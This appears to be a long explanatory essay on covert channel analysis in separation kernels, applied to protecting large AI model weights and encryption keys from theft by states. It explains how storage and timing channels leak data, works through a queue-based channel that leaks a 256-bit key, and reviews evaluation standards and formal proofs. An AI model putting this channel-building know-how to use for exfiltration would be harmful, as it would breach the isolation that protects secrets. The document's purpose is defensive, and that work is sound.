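# Covert channel analysis in separation kernels and the theft of large model weights

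## Separation kernels, covert channels and model weights

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides a computer into isolated partitions and permits only the information flows listed in its configuration. Engineers use separation kernels in encryption equipment and other military systems, and use closely related kernels in aircraft, where a fault or hostile program in one partition must not affect another. A covert channel is a path not intended for communication that two programs can use together to pass information against the security policy. Covert channel analysis means finding these paths, estimating the maximum rate of each and deciding how to treat it. The field developed around classified files and encryption keys, most of them small. The weights of a large AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a channel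 of a few bits per second that could leak an encryption key in minutes would need thousands of years to leak the weights.

### One machine that behaves like several

The separation kernel was a response to a practical problem with the security kernels of the 1970s, which enforced a single policy over a whole machine. That policy was typically the military rule that information may flow from a lower classification to a higher one but never back. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, pointed out that ordinary functions often conflicted with this rule. A print spooler, which queues documents for the printer, has to read files at every classification and then delete them, but deleting a low file from a high program counts as a downward flow. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, but someone then had to prove each exempt program safe, and no one had defined precisely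 what the proof should show.

Rushby proposed starting instead with a system in which every function sits in its own box and a few wires join the boxes. Much of the security comes from having no wires between the other boxes. He argued that a kernel can put all the boxes on one processor without losing that security if the components "cannot distinguish" the shared machine from a set of separate ones. The kernel provides the boxes and wires, while a few trusted components, such as a file server or a filter, control which information may go where.

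Rushby's working example was the Secure User Environment, a kernel that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Each component, which Rushby called a "regime" and later writers call a partition, had a fixed region of memory and exclusive use of its devices. The designers excluded direct memory access, by which a device reads and writes memory without passing through the processor's protection hardware. They also left out scheduling, so each partition ran until it yielded the processor.

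To verify such a kernel, Rushby suggested "cutting" the permitted wires on paper, by giving each end its own copy of the memory the two ends share, and then proving that the partitions have become completely isolated. If they have, the permitted wires were the only connections. Suppose the machine has two partitions, RED and BLACK, and let BLACKABS be the function that picks out of the machine's whole state the part that BLACK can perceive. Whenever an operation on RED's behalf takes the machine from state X to state Y, the proof must show that

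BLACKABS(X) = BLACKABS(Y).

In other words, RED's operation leaves no change that BLACK can detect. Five further conditions cover the operation's effect on RED itself, the behaviour of devices and the choice of the next operation. All of them compare states, and none accounts for how long an operation takes. A kernel could therefore satisfy the proof and still let one partition signal to another through timing.

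In current designs a partition is an isolated compartment with its own memory, devices and processor time. According to Nguyen, Levin and Irvine's *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*, a program in one partition can neither detect nor receive the actions of a program in another unless the kernel has set up an explicit means for it. The configuration data specify how the kernel allocates memory, devices and time, and which flows it allows. In the simplest kernels these data stay fixed once the machine has started. Others can switch to a second, preloaded configuration, for instance after a device fails. Their paper describes a draft of the US government's requirements for separation kernels. The Information Assurance Directorate published the final version in 2007 as the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High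 Robustness*.

The design approach built on these kernels is called MILS. The name was originally an acronym for "multiple independent levels of security", but Rushby (2008) says in *Separation and Integration in MILS* that it is now best treated as just a name. A MILS designer first draws the system as separate components joined by one-way channels, keeping the trusted components as simple as possible, and then decides which components can share a processor, a network or a disk.

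Rushby's example is an encryption controller, which takes messages from a private "red" network, encrypts their contents and sends them over a public "black" one. The software on the red and black sides is too large to verify and may include an ordinary operating system. Data can pass from red to black through the encryption unit or through a small trusted bypass for message headers, which switches on the black network must be able to read. Because malicious red software could try to disguise secret data as headers, the bypass lets through only what looks like a valid header, at a low rate. The design therefore tolerates a small leak and relies on these restrictions to limit it.

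### Covert, storage, timing and side channels

The study of such leaks goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data, and asked how to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner. Blocking direct access is not enough, because the service can write to a file that its owner reads later, or encode the data in the bill it sends. It can also lock and unlock a shared file while the owner's program tests the lock, or alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use so that another program running at the same time can detect the change in the machine's performance.

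Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. He classified files and locks as storage channels, and the bill for the service as a legitimate channel. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, researchers now count both storage and timing channels as covert, and use "information hiding" for illicit information inside a message that the policy permits.

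In a separation kernel, the two ends of a covert channel sit in different partitions. A malicious sender inside the protected partition can read the secret but has no permitted way to export it, while a receiver outside has a way out but no access to the secret. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes the pair as two Trojan horses, or programs planted by an attacker, and adds that the receiver is unnecessary if a person can read the sender's signal directly. The sender's task is the harder one, because it has to get into the protected partition, find the data, encode them and transmit for a long time without setting off alarms. Millen lists these difficulties, and as evidence that anyone has tried this outside the laboratory he cites a one-word remark by Bob Morris at a workshop, "Yes." The remark gives no case to examine, but defenders against a capable state would be unwise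 to rely on the lack of documented cases.

A storage channel is a covert channel in which the sender changes some stored state that the receiver can observe. For example, two office workers who are forbidden to talk but share a printer could communicate through its paper tray. One leaves the tray full for a 1 or empty for a 0, and the other looks in the tray. Millen came across an example in computing early in his career, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the standard model of military security. The kernel's designer explained that a highly classified program could use up the disk quota and that a less classified program could detect the shortage.

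In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures it. The same office worker could send the printer a long document for a 1 and nothing for a 0, while the colleague prints a single page and times the wait. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that the message lies in when something happens rather than what happens. Rushby gave two examples for separation kernels in 2008. The sender can empty the processor's cache, a small fast memory that partitions take turns using, which slows down the partition that runs next. It can also encode a bit in when it gives up the processor, which the 1981 kernel let every partition choose.

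The line between storage and timing channels is not always clear. Millen recalls a disk-arm channel that experts could classify either way, because the arm's position is stored state but the receiver learns it from a delay. The distinction still matters to an evaluator, because a search through a system's stored variables may miss a signal that exists only as a delay.

Unlike a covert channel, a side channel leaks information without the sender's cooperation. An uncompromised encryption program may take slightly longer with some keys than with others, or its hardware may emit faint radio signals, and an eavesdropper can infer the secret from these traces. A shared cache can serve as either kind of channel. With a covert channel, the attacker controls both ends and can choose a clear signal, repeat it and correct errors, but must first plant a program where it can access the secret.

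Lampson doubted that designers could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also wrote that noise does not close a channel. As long as the sender has any effect on the machine, a suitable code will carry the information reliably, though perhaps very slowly. He thought covert channels could in principle be blocked by controlling everything a program does to the machine, for example by slowing it down or adding spurious disk traffic, but he expected this to be expensive. If a customer could accept some leakage, a cheaper option was to limit the channels' capacity. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably; evaluation documents call it bandwidth. Later evaluators largely took this approach and set thresholds for the rates they would accept. The official US handbook for this work is the National Computer Security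 Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993).

### Weights and the states that might steal them

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

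States also have reasons other than money to steal model weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and RAND was concerned that future models' abilities in fields such as cyber operations and biotechnology may matter to national security. A rival government could use such a model for its military or intelligence services without ever appearing among the developer's customers.

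RAND drew on interviews with about thirty specialists to define five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, meaning the few to which such a state gives its best people and tools. RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, formally verifying key hardware, and adding noise or delays to counter side channels. Its rules on data transfer would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

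The specialists agreed far less about Security Level 5 (SL5) than about the lower levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore better read as a description of the attacker to plan for than as a tested set of measures.

### The example host and the size argument

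An imaginary machine, the example host, makes the quantities concrete. It is an illustration and not a deployed product. A separation kernel divides it into three partitions:

| Partition | Contents | Size of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights partition | The weights of one large model | 500 GB, or 4 × 10¹² bits |
| Key partition | One storage key, which encrypts the stored copy of the weights | 256 bits |
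| Network partition | The only link to the outside world | None |

The configuration lets requests pass from the network partition to the weights partition and answers pass back, but it lists no path from the key partition to the network partition. The attacker has planted a sender in one of the protected partitions and a receiver in the network partition, and looks for a covert channel between them. Assuming that the weights take up 500 gigabytes is conservative, because RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024, and a larger file would take longer to steal. At 500 gigabytes, the weights are about 16 billion times larger than the key.

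A covert channel of 100 bits per second would need more than a thousand years to carry 4 × 10¹² bits of model weights, and the model would have lost its value long before then. Channels that slow are therefore a minor threat to the weights, and defenders can concentrate on faster paths and on an egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data may leave the machine in a given time.

RAND adopted part of this reasoning, taking as a working assumption that the large size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. It also judged a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, partly because the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away. Its specialists disagreed sharply about limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some called the measure extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others expected it to fail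 against thieves and severely harm legitimate use.

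## What security evaluations require about covert channels

The covert channel limits that engineers still quote come from the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The department published the criteria in 1983 and adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. They sort systems into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top, with numbered classes inside the upper divisions. Only the three highest classes, B2, B3 and A1, require covert channel analysis.

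### The Orange Book classes

A developer seeking class B2 had to make "a thorough search for covert storage channels" and determine the maximum rate of each, by measurement or engineering estimate. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, so a buyer could infer nothing about timing channels from a B2 rating. Rushby's proof of 1981 also left them out. According to the National Computer Security Center, a B3 developer had to identify every component that could act as an independent source of timing, such as a processor or a disk controller. Class A1 required formal (mathematical) analysis, although developers could still look for timing channels informally. They also had to justify any known channel that they left in the system.

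These requirements make sense only where the system enforces a policy that users cannot override. If users may share their files freely, a malicious program running on a user's behalf can give the files away by ordinary means and does not need a covert channel. The Center also left out channels that only administrators could use, because an administrator who wanted to leak data would have easier ways to do it.

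The policy also determines which paths count as covert. Under the military rule, a low program may send information to a high one, so a hidden path in that direction does not violate the rule. If the policy forbids two programs to communicate at all, a hidden path in either direction violates it. The National Computer Security Center used this comparison to show that a strict separation policy can produce more covert channels than a multilevel one on the same operating system. The strict policy applies to the key and network partitions of the example host, so an evaluator would have to look for signals in both directions.

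### What developers had to show

Under the Center's 1993 guide, developers had to complete the usual steps of covert channel analysis and also show that they had treated every channel according to a stated policy. Some of the guide's advice went beyond the Orange Book, but only the Orange Book was binding.

To show that the search was thorough, developers had to name the material they had searched, including reference manuals and the design specification. The Center advised adding source code and processor specifications if the method covered them. Whichever identification method a developer chose, independent evaluators who applied it to the same material should get the same results. For each storage channel, the documentation was to name the stored variable that carries the signal and the system operations that change or reveal it. Developers also had to distinguish channels that were possible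 in theory from those that a program could really use.

Developers were to calculate the maximum rate under assumptions that favour the attacker: the channel has no noise, no other program delays the sender or receiver, and the two need no time to synchronise. They were to time the fastest operations available and record the processor speed, memory and cache sizes, and system configuration, so that whoever approved an installation could judge whether its channels might be faster than those measured.

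The Center also told developers to consider the combined bandwidth of several channels, although no Orange Book requirement or recommendation mentioned this. The Orange Book's thresholds apply to single channels, so a system with fifty channels of 0.9 bits per second would keep each one below the usual limit of 1 bit per second, but an attacker who could use them all at once could send 45 bits per second.

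Developers could treat a known channel in three ways. They could eliminate it by changing the design, for example by giving each program a fixed share of a resource instead of letting programs compete for it. If that was impractical, they could limit the channel by adding noise or delay. They could also leave it open and deter its use by auditing, which means recording the relevant events so that administrators can detect a leak. If developers limited a channel, they had to test whether the measure worked. The National Computer Security Center accepted an estimate of the channel's original data rate but wanted a measurement of the rate that remained.

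Auditing is the weakest of these treatments. The Orange Book required systems to be able to audit storage channels, but did not require anyone to turn auditing on. Covert signals often use the same operations as legitimate programs, so investigators may not be able to tell them apart in a log. Even when the log reveals a leak, investigators usually cannot tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The Center considered auditing impractical for some timing channels.

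### The thresholds and the reasons for them

Section 8 of the Orange Book, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, was meant to give developers an idea of how high a "high" covert channel rate is. It sets the threshold at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if a program could leak information as fast as a terminal could display it.

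The guideline treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because every multilevel system has some slow channels built deep into its design, and slowing them further often slows the machine for legitimate users too. It advises developers to provide auditing wherever possible for channels that may exceed 0.1 bits per second, since auditing lets administrators detect a serious leak and need not harm performance. It gives no reason for that threshold.

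Applied to the example host, the thresholds give very different protection to the key and to the weights:

| Maximum rate | Advice in the guideline | Time to leak the 256-bit key | Time to leak 500 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | About 3 seconds | About 1,300 years |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | About 4 minutes | About 127,000 years |
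| 0.1 bits per second | Provide auditing above this rate | About 43 minutes | About 1.3 million years |

In its 1993 guide, the National Computer Security Center read the advice more strictly, saying that developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible and reduce those they could not eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. It conceded that these two limits were "not justified based on any specific policy".

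To earn a rating, a developer had to find the covert channels, state their rates and document the trade-offs in restricting them. The figures above were not pass marks, so a secure system could contain a channel faster than 1 bit per second. The Center left the limits to accreditors, the officials who approve a particular installation, because they know what the machine will hold and who will use it.

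### From a separate analysis to a general one

The Orange Book and its companion volumes (Department of Defense Computer Security Center, *DoD Rainbow Series*, 1985) went out of force on 1 January 2000. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, succeeded them. A government or group of customers can write a protection profile, which lists the requirements for a type of product. The developer of a specific product then writes a security target, which lists the requirements the developer claims it meets. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how rigorously evaluators check those claims.

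Version 2 of the Common Criteria dealt with covert channels in two places. One was AVA_CCA, a family of assurance requirements for finding channels and estimating their capacity. It applied from EAL5 upwards and had three grades, of which the second required a systematic search and the third an exhaustive one.

A separate set of requirements, FDP_IFF.3 to FDP_IFF.6, covered what the product itself must do about "illicit information flows":

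- FDP_IFF.3 limits the capacity of specified flows to a stated maximum.
- FDP_IFF.4 also eliminates some of them.
- FDP_IFF.5 allows none at all.
- FDP_IFF.6 requires the product to monitor flows that exceed a stated maximum.

The standard leaves the maximum blank, and the author of the profile or security target fills it in. A developer could therefore set a limit that suits the secret, or one that the product already meets.

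Version 3 of the Common Criteria removed AVA_CCA and moved covert channels into AVA_VAN, the general search for vulnerabilities. CC:2022, the current edition, keeps that arrangement and still offers FDP_IFF.3 to FDP_IFF.6. Evaluators can still treat a covert channel as a vulnerability, but they no longer routinely receive a separate covert channel analysis at the high assurance levels, so more depends on the protection profile and the evaluator's judgement.

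### The separation kernel profile

The Information Assurance Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, based its 2007 profile for separation kernels on version 2.3 of the Common Criteria, which still included AVA_CCA. The directorate combined requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with its own, so it claimed no standard assurance level for the profile. Countries that use the Common Criteria had agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL4, and the United States would accept only its own evaluations against this profile.

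The profile distinguishes a covert channel from a kernel failure. The kernel is faulty if one partition can send data to another, against the policy, through memory or a device that the kernel makes available to programs. A covert channel works indirectly, through resources internal to the kernel. In the example host, a memory region that the key partition can write and the network partition can read would be a kernel failure. An internal kernel table that one partition fills and the other finds full could be a covert channel.

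Under the profile, vendors analysed their own kernels, and NSA checked the results by testing and further analysis. Each kernel had to satisfy the directorate's "covert channel mitigation metrics" and enforce minimum and maximum quotas for resources such as memory and processing time. The directorate said the quotas were meant to prevent denial of service, in which one program starves the others, but quotas can also close storage channels that depend on exhausting a shared resource. They close these channels fully only if each partition's share is fixed. If a partition may take more than its guaranteed minimum, it competes with the others for the rest, and they may be able to observe its demand.

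The profile also requires that, if covert channels remain, every program running on the kernel be trustworthy enough, given the assets it can reach, to outweigh the risk that it will use the channels. A more valuable secret therefore requires more trustworthy software, but this requirement does not limit how fast a channel may be.

That condition is difficult to meet. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center called the ability to run untrusted applications safely one of the main principles of trusted systems. It considered it impractical to include in the trusted part every application that might hide a Trojan horse. The software that serves a large model is large and changes often, so the owner of the example host could hardly verify everything in the weights partition. In practice the owner would have to remove the channels, restrict them, or accept the risk.

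The directorate withdrew the profile in 2011. The profile had warned that conformance alone "does not offer sufficient confidence" that a larger system built on the kernel would protect national security information. The system's designer still had to write a sound configuration, and someone had to judge whether it suited the application.

### Where NSA thought the analysis worthwhile

Two years before the profile, NSA had advised engineers on when to carry out a covert channel analysis at all. NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005) covers embedded systems, such as those in aircraft, that use an evaluated separation kernel to keep several classifications of data on one processor. It sets out four scenarios:

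| Scenario | Physical risk | Data on the machine | Network connections | Covert channel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Unclassified to Secret | Limited | Not necessary |
| B | Low | Unclassified to Top Secret | Limited | Systematic, with a focus on cryptographic data |
| C | High | Unclassified to Secret | Unclassified and Secret military networks | Systematic |
| D | High | Unclassified to Top Secret, including specially restricted intelligence | As in C, plus the Top Secret intelligence network | None given; redesign the system |

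In Scenario A, every user is an American with a Secret clearance and the machine holds nothing classified above Secret, so a leak between partitions would reach only people cleared to see the data. The other scenarios include users with lower clearances or none. For Scenario D, NSA judged that adequate protection would exceed even its "high robustness" grade and would probably be impractical, so it advised dividing the system into machines that fit the other scenarios.

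The entry for Scenario B comes closest to ranking secrets by size. It directs the analysis towards cryptographic data, including keys, on a machine that may also hold much larger Top Secret files. The summary of the guidance doesn't include a reason, but the priority makes sense for slow channels, which would take far less time to leak a key than a large file.

### The control now in use

The current US rule is SC-31 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations start from a baseline, a standard set of controls for systems of a given importance, and add or remove controls to suit their own risks. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the control's text from the catalogue's fifth revision.

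The basic control has two parts. The organisation must identify the aspects of communication within the system that could provide covert storage or timing channels, and must estimate the maximum rate of those channels. It can choose to cover storage channels, timing channels or both. It need not reduce any of them unless it also adopts the second of three optional enhancements:

1. Test a subset of the channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.
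2. Reduce the maximum rate to values that the organisation sets.
3. Measure the rate of selected channels in the system's operational environment.

A covert channel's rate measured on a working machine will usually be lower than under the noiseless conditions that the 1993 guide assumed, because ordinary activity adds noise and delay. The measured rate is useful for judging a leak under normal load, but an attacker who can wait until the machine is idle may achieve a higher one, so a safe limit should still be based on the maximum rate.

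The guidance for SC-31 recommends covert channel analysis for systems where information could cross between security domains, such as a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to an outside network. The example host fits that description. However, SC-31 is not in any of the baselines that CSF Tools lists, which are the low, moderate, high and privacy baselines and three for industrial control systems. A company could therefore meet the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

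### Matching the rate to the secret

The Orange Book's thresholds are the same whatever data a system holds, and neither the Common Criteria nor SC-31 provides a method for choosing a limit. The 1993 guide does. In it, the National Computer Security Center argued that nobody could set the right limits without studying the threat in a particular setting, and it compared two cases.

The first system processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 by 512 pixels of 8 bits, about 2.1 million bits in all, and a job may involve 10,000 images. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. A thief could take up to 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the 10,000. The Center called this threat negligible and was prepared to accept 10,000 bits per second or more, because a longer theft would probably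 show up in the audit records.

This is an early version of the size argument, and it depends heavily on someone detecting the channel. An undetected channel would leak the whole collection in about 24 days. The weights in the example host are about 190 times larger and would take nearly 13 years to leak at the same rate.

The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak one in under 11 minutes, leaving the thief most of the working day to use it. The Center therefore proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second, fifty times below the rate at which the Orange Book advised auditing. The figure follows from dividing the size of the secret by the time for which it remains useful:

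64 bits ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 0.002 bits per second.

By the same calculation, if the owner of the example host kept one 256-bit storage key for a year, the limit would be about 0.000008 bits per second, or roughly one bit every day and a half. Few designers could guarantee a rate that low by adding noise or delay, so they would do better to eliminate the channel or change the key more often.

The Center also considered who could receive the leak. It thought channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a B2 system that held only Secret and Top Secret data, as long as nothing could leak below Secret. The same rates might be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of classifications. Even the satellite system had an exception, because information about the source of the images might be classified higher than the images themselves. The Center suggested that trusted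 software might have to process that information separately.

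## How storage channels are found and removed

Analysts must find a covert channel before they can set a limit for it. Storage channels often use bookkeeping variables, such as a count of free disk blocks, rather than files or messages. File access rules usually do not cover these variables.

### The shared resource matrix

In 1983 the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to find covert channels, the shared resource matrix. The analyst works in five steps:

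1. List the attributes of every resource that partitions share. An attribute is a single property, such as a file's length or whether the file is locked.
2. List the kernel operations that can read or change those attributes.
3. Draw a table with a row for each operation and a column for each attribute, and mark R where the operation reads the attribute and M where it modifies it.
4. Add the indirect reads. If an operation reads one attribute, and the kernel sets that attribute according to a second one, the operation also reveals something about the second. The analyst adds an R for it and repeats the step until no new marks appear.
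5. Examine every attribute that one partition can modify and another can read, and decide whether the two could use it to communicate against the policy.

Kemmerer set four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They also need some way to start together and take turns in the right order.

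Analysts label each candidate in the table with a letter. L means the policy already permits the two partitions to communicate this way, N means the receiver would learn nothing useful, and S means the sender and receiver are the same program. The remaining candidates get a P, for potential channel. To show that a potential channel is real, the analyst has to describe how two programs could use it. Some candidates fail this test because the kernel never reaches the state the signal would need.

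### A queue that reports when it is full

Suppose the owner of the example host adds a link so that the network partition can ask the key partition to change the storage key. Nothing should pass in the other direction. The kernel builds the link from an outgoing buffer on the network side and an incoming queue on the key side. The network partition calls Send to put a message in the buffer, the kernel's Transfer operation moves it to the queue, and the key partition calls Receive to take it out. To avoid losing messages, Transfer leaves them in the buffer while the queue is full. Once the buffer is also full, Send returns "queue full".

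At first the table looks harmless. Send reads and modifies only the buffer, and Receive reads and modifies only the queue, so the two partitions appear to share nothing. Step 4 adds the two indirect reads:

| Operation | Caller | Outgoing buffer | Incoming queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Network partition | R, M | R (indirect) |
| Transfer | Kernel | R, M | R, M |
| Receive | Key partition | R (indirect) | R, M |

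Send reads the buffer, and Transfer empties the buffer only if the queue has room, so Send reveals something about the queue. By the same reasoning, Receive reveals something about the buffer. The buffer column gets an L because it describes the permitted flow from the network partition to the key partition. The queue column gets a P because the key partition can modify the queue and the network partition can indirectly read it.

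All four of Kemmerer's conditions hold. Both partitions can access the queue's state. A malicious program in the key partition can let the queue fill up or make room in it, and a cooperating program in the network partition can detect the difference in the reply to Send. If the partitions run on a fixed schedule, it synchronizes the two programs. At one bit per turn and ten turns a second, the 256-bit key would leak in about 26 seconds.

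The owner can close the channel by letting the link lose messages. Transfer then empties the buffer on every turn and discards whatever does not fit in the queue, so the reply to Send depends only on what the network partition has sent. The network partition can repeat each request on a fixed schedule in case the first copy was lost.

After the repair, Transfer still reads the queue to see what fits and still modifies the buffer. An analyst who redraws the table from the read and modify marks alone would add the indirect read again and report a channel that no longer exists. The indirect read belongs in the table only if the change to the buffer depends on the state of the queue, and the repair removed that dependence.

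Rushby discussed several other designs for one-way links. One design keeps only the latest complete message, which works when each sensor reading replaces the previous one but not when each reading gives only the change since the last. In another, the two partitions exchange a fixed amount of data in each time frame, so the receiver always keeps up. If the sender needs acknowledgements, the designer can permit the reverse signal but put a trusted filter in its path, as in the US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump.

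Other channels are harder to remove, because ordinary programs rely on the behaviour that causes them. UNIX does not let a program remove a directory that still contains files. On a multilevel version of UNIX, a low program could try to remove a directory that a high program uses and learn from the result whether the directory was empty. Multics, an earlier operating system, let programs remove directories that contained files, so it did not have this channel. The National Computer Security Center considered it undesirable to change UNIX to match, since existing programs might depend on the rule.

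Separation kernels avoid many of these conflicts by offering programs fewer services. *An Analysis of Three Kernel-based Multilevel Security Architectures* (Levin, Irvine and Nguyen, 2006) describes an extreme case in which programs cannot create new resources while the machine runs and the kernel never reallocates existing ones. A more flexible kernel is more complex, so its developers can be less confident that they have avoided or documented every channel.

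### Searching the program text

A shared resource matrix can be built from almost any description of a system, including a reference manual, but an incomplete description gives an incomplete matrix. The Center illustrated this with three file-system variables in Xenix, a version of UNIX. It compared a matrix built from the manuals with the results of an automated tool that analyzed the source code of Secure Xenix. The matrix from the manuals lacked about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the entries for the operations it did include were missing marks. An analyst can build the matrix from source code instead, but in 1993 no tool could do this automatically, and doing it by hand was slow and error-prone.

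Syntactic information-flow analysis starts from the program text, or from a formal specification, and assigns a flow of information to every statement. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. In "if v = k then w := b else w := c", information also flows from v to w, because anyone who sees w may learn whether v equals k. The analyst gives each variable a security level and requires every flow to satisfy a rule such as

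level(a) ≥ level(b).

A theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks mathematical proofs, then tries to prove that each flow obeys the rule. Any flow for which it cannot prove this may be a covert channel.

Most of the failed proofs are false alarms. When analysts applied such a tool to SCOMP, a secure system made by Honeywell, they could not prove 68 formulas, and only 14 of these represented covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and 116 of them were false. One reason is that a kernel's internal variables have no fixed security level. They take on the level of whichever program is using them, and a purely syntactic tool does not account for the checks the kernel makes before it lets the program continue.

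Later researchers reduced the false alarms by working out which programs could reach each variable before they applied the security rules. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. The method also could not reveal hardware channels, because source code does not describe the hardware. Analysts who worked from a formal specification could also miss code in the finished system that the specification left out. In SCOMP, this included code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance.

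### Noninterference

An analyst who searches for channels can never be sure of having found the last one. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined what it would mean for there to be none. Their property, noninterference, treats the kernel as a machine that receives inputs from programs and returns outputs. Let X and Y be two programs, and let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Y(w) is the output that Y receives for that last input, and w/X is the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

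Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Y must always see what it would have seen if X had never done anything. The original link in the example host fails this test. Let X be the key partition and Y the network partition. Suppose the queue and buffer fill up, the key partition removes some messages, and the network partition then calls Send. The kernel accepts the new message. If the key partition's inputs are deleted, the queue stays full and the kernel refuses the message.

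Nobody can check every possible sequence of inputs, so Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the problem to checking single steps. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y could not tell them apart through any present or future output. X does not interfere with Y exactly when every input from X leaves the machine in a state that is Y-equivalent to the one before. Rushby expressed the same idea in 1981 by requiring that an operation by RED leave BLACK's view unchanged.

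A failed unwinding proof can also reveal a channel. *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (2015) describes an attempt to verify a specification based on ARINC 653, a standard for partitioned software in aircraft. The attempt involved 217 lemmas and theorems and about 7,000 lines of proof. The standard's operation for sending to a queue returned different status codes depending on whether the queue had room. The standard also forbade message loss, so the kernel could not deliver a message while the destination queue was full. The researchers closed the channel by allowing messages to be lost, as in the example host.

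*Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) lists six covert channels in ARINC 653, several of which don't involve messages. For example, when a partition creates a communication port, the kernel gives it a number that is unique across the machine. If the kernel issues these numbers in order, each partition can infer from its own port numbers how many ports the others have created. Two partitions with no link between them could use this to communicate.

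The Center called noninterference analysis "optimistic" because the analyst tries to prove that no interference exists. It thought the method was better suited to showing that trusted programs are isolated than to analysing a kernel with many shared variables. It also judged manual proofs impractical for large systems, and suitable tools did not exist in 1993.

The original definition is also a poor fit for systems where information may flow only through an intermediary. In Rushby's encryption controller, red data may reach the black network only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Researchers use a variant called intransitive noninterference for such systems, which lets A send information to C only through B, a trusted intermediary (*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security*, 2026). The property does not limit what B passes on. If the example host is configured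 to let the weights partition send answers to the network partition, a proof of noninterference does not rule out a malicious program hiding secrets in those answers.

### The seL4 proof

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) applied this approach to a complete working kernel. They presented what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel, a kernel that leaves most operating-system services to ordinary programs. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel. It assumes that all programs running after start-up are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration.

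Murray and colleagues proved their security property for a simpler abstract specification rather than directly for the C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had established that the code does only what the specification allows, and the team used it to extend the security property to the code. This works only if programs cannot observe the outcome of any choice that the specification leaves open, because the code could base such a choice on a secret. The team found several open choices whose outcomes programs could observe and had to make the specification more precise, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

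The property they proved is a variant of intransitive noninterference called nonleakage. Let s and t be two states that the machine can reach, and let p be a partition. The theorem can be put as follows:

*If s and t look the same to the scheduler, to p, and to every partition that the policy allows to influence p during the next n steps, then they still look the same to p after those n steps.*

A step is either everything a partition does between two ticks of the timer or the scheduler's work at a tick. If two copies of the example host differ only in the value of the storage key, and the policy gives the key partition no way to influence the network partition, the network partition's contents will be the same on both machines after any number of steps. But influence can be indirect. If the policy lets the key partition send data to the weights partition, and the weights partition answer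 the network partition, information about the key can reach the network by that route without violating the theorem. The owner would have to rely on the software in the weights partition to stop it.

The theorem holds only if the system's designer configures seL4 in a particular way:

- Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, with time slices of fixed length. The team added this scheduler to seL4 because the original one did not isolate partitions.
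- The timer is the only device that may interrupt the processor. The kernel does not isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's, so each partition has to keep checking its devices instead.
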